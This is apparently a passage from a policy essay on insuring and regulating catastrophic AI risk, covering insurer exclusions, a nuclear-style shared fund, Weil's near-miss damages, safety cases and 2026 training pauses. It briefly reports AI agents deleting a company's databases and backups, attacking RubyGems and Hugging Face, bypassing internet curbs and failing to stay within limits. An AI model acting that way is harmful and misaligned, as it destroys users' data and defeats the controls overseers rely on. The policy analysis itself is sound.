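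Insurers have been reducing their cover for AI. From January 2026, American insurers could use standard wording in general business policies to exclude injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most businesses had not checked theirs.

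Some cyber insurers, by contrast, now cover AI explicitly. But a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). It may pay nothing if no intruder was involved. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent at PocketOS used a valid access key to delete the company's production databases and their backups in nine seconds.

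A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, but the damage in Ramakrishnan's example is 4,000 times that. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the *Hindustan Times* that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in claiming a shortage because he sells AI insurance, but brokers quoted in the same article also describe one.

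Insurers can have good reason to avoid covering AI even if it is not especially dangerous, because one fault can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $100 million a year and hardly ever more than $130 million. If all the businesses use the same model and claims arise only from a fault that affects them all, it will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year in a hundred. The average is the same, but the insurer must be able to find $10 billion at once. According to AI Central, an executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one faulty model.

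Some people in the industry want the US government to cover losses above what insurers will pay. That would compensate victims with public money, but it wouldn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because developers would still pay nothing beyond their own assets and insurance.

### A shared fund, as for nuclear power

American nuclear operators share the risk of a major accident, which provides more cover than any single insurer will sell. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each large nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operator of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

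U.S. nuclear operators share the bill for a serious accident, so each has a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute through which they inspect one another's plants, although fear of public opposition probably motivated them as much as the shared bill did. Victims of a serious accident can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless.

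The weakness is the cap. The Japanese government has put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, so an American accident on that scale would cost several times more than the fund could pay. Critics also consider the cap a subsidy, because operators don't pay to insure against the worst accidents. Nuclear plants also need a licence, so their record cannot show that a shared fund would be enough by itself.

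The nuclear model would need changes to suit AI, because there are more than ninety American reactors but only a handful of leading AI developers. If five developers each promised $10 billion, the fund would cover a quarter of a $200 billion catastrophe. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes something similar. He wants a law requiring the major developers to carry insurance for catastrophes only, preferably through a single insurer that they own together, and barring them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. A jointly owned insurer would have a strong reason to inspect its members, but the members would be competitors with secrets to protect and might agree to inspect one another leniently.

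### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts charge developers in advance for harm that nobody could pay for. Courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of a much larger one.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a clinic's computers and does $2 million of damage. Experts estimate that the same flaw had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe instead. The expected loss is $100 million, so the court orders the developer to pay $102 million. A company with $5 billion can pay this, and if every such near miss led to the same charge, developers would on average pay for the catastrophe before it happened.

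This solves the problem of collecting money from a bankrupt company, but it depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the extra charge would be $1 billion. American law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court has also said that awards far above nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, and the extra charge in the example is fifty times. Weil accepts that legislators are more likely than courts to make a change this large.

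Weil also concedes that his scheme would work poorly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first, or if developers expected that to happen. Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer might stop its agents from attacking clinics without fixing whatever led them to attack anything. Weil would therefore make the extra charge depend heavily on whether the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the large risk.

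Developers might also hide near misses. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and a possible $100 million surcharge would discourage them further. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for or report the harm they cause. Weil's scheme seems to need such a rule, since outsiders took four months to link OpenAI's agents to the attack on RubyGems.

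Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how much courts can do. Weil wants strict liability, partly because current negligence law doesn't treat withholding a model as a precaution a developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find that releasing a product was itself negligent, as Pennsylvania's highest court has held for drugs that are too harmful for anyone to take. He also worries that strict liability would deter useful releases. A freely available model that finds software flaws might help a few attackers and many more defenders, but its developer would pay for the attacks without earning anything from the protection.

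Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued against treating liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan, by contrast, has come to favor oversight before harm occurs. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, but he now thinks independent experts or officials urgently need the power to check developers' work, because dangerous capabilities are emerging.

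### Permission before training or release

Under a licensing system, a company may not operate until a regulator approves. For irreversible harm, licensing has the great advantage of not depending on anyone's ability to pay afterwards. Shavell notes two limits: a regulator has to know what to require, and a company that follows the rules pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it may still do too much of a dangerous activity. The first limit is serious for AI because most of the experts work for the developers.

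In a safety case, a company presents a documented argument, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Tests that find no problems cannot rule out rare disasters, so a developer would need other arguments, for instance that its model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, or that its controls would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it.

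A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that engineers had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft but had missed the danger. They had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flights was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork. That assumption is another form of the presumption of correct working, which a safety case is meant to guard against. A safety case therefore needs a reviewer who is independent of its author and can reject it.

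OpenAI was still testing the main model behind the attack on Hugging Face, so a check before public release would have come too late. For systems that can act outside their test environment, developers would need approval before the riskier stages of training and testing. They know less then about what the system will be able to do, so the case for approval would have to rest more on the controls than on evidence about the model.

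Staged deployment is a cheaper option for many systems. The benefits agency could let its system grant claims for a year before allowing it to refuse any. The agency can recover many wrong payments, but a family that loses its home because of a wrongful refusal may not get it back. A developer could offer an agent to 1,000 customers, then to 10,000, and remain able to withdraw it.

An early stage with no serious failures gives only limited reassurance about later ones. By the 3/n rule, such a record is consistent with as many as 30 serious failures in a next stage with ten times as many uses. Releasing a system in stages therefore helps most with failures that do limited damage the first time. It doesn't help at all once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, because the developer can't take back the copies.

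### Harm to the people and records behind the remedy

Every remedy discussed so far needs evidence, money and a working court, and some failures could destroy these. Even a small system can destroy evidence, as the PocketOS agent did when it deleted both the data and the backups. If the benefits system erased the records of whom it had refused, the agency could not find the people it owed. An operator can prevent this quite cheaply by keeping logs, backups and payment systems where the machine cannot access them, and this should be part of the condition for deploying any system.

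A society cannot easily protect itself against an attack that disables its banks, courts and regulators together. Insurers could not pay claims, and a compensation fund would be worthless. The threat of a lawsuit would not deter the developer, who would know that nobody could sue. Weil acknowledges that neither insurance nor shared liability helps if nobody is alive to sue or the legal system has stopped working.

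For such harms, the deployment condition can only require prevention. Taken literally, it would forbid any system with the slightest chance of causing them, and nobody can show that the chance is zero. But even a very small chance matters, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone on Earth amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, before counting the loss of all later generations. No test could measure a chance that small, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's argument without the statistics that make an airliner's safety credible.

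### Pauses and promises in 2026

Developers paused some work in 2026. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its September publication *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August publication *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI stopped the remaining tool-use training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

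OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These decisions show that a leading company can stop work worth a great deal of money, which weakens the claim that competition makes pauses impossible. But most of the decisions followed incidents, and each company decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. That resembles the conclusion of a safety case, except that no outsider could reject it. Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause earlier in the year. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer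 pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The auditor could do some of what an independent reader would do, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

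California's law on powerful models is binding but relies mainly on disclosure. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it caps financial penalties at $1 million. A penalty of that size would hardly affect a company's decision about whether to spend $200 million on safety.

### What prior approval costs

Delay can also kill people, as it can with driverless cars. If a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a month, a six-month review would lead to 6,000 deaths that the model could have helped prevent, and nobody can give those patients a remedy either. Irreversible harm is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer waiting.

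The review would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe killing 10 million people by more than 0.06 percentage points. Reasonable people will disagree about whether a review could do that, because nobody can measure such a small change in risk. For a system that could kill a few people at most, the same calculation would usually favour a much shorter review or none.

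Approval also favours large companies. If preparing a safety case costs $20 million, that is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $100 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $40 million. Minimum asset rules have the same fault. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who were willing to pay for the risk they created.

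Regulators can limit the burden on start-ups by requiring a licence only for systems that could do catastrophic damage, whoever builds them. Most start-ups would not need one, because they adapt other companies' models for uses where a mistake harms a few people who can be compensated. A small company that builds a system able to attack power grids should not be exempt, because small companies are the least able to pay for the damage.

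### Evidence that would help to decide

Insurance prices would provide some of the missing evidence. If several independent insurers offered a developer $10 billion of cover for $10 million a year, that would suggest they put the annual chance of a full claim at no more than about 0.1%, and they would lose their own money if they were wrong. Supporters of liability could then argue that it was working and that licences would add little. If insurers inspected the same developer and still refused cover at any reasonable price, the case for prior approval would be stronger. Insurers should have to give reasons for refusing, because they may turn down a moderate risk simply because all the claims would arrive together.

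If developers had to report near misses, researchers could test Weil's scheme by checking whether large accidents usually follow smaller ones with the same cause, as they often do in aviation. Charging for near misses could prevent a good deal of harm if large accidents follow this pattern, but not if the worst ones come without warning.

Regulators could also test whether anyone can judge a safety case. They could give reviewers 40 cases, half with a serious flaw planted by experts, and count how many flaws the reviewers found and how many sound cases they rejected. If reviewers missed most of the flaws, their approval would be weak evidence of safety, and critics could fairly call the delay wasted. Finding nearly all of them would show that review gives the public some protection against disasters that would leave nobody to make a claim, and that insurers therefore cannot price.
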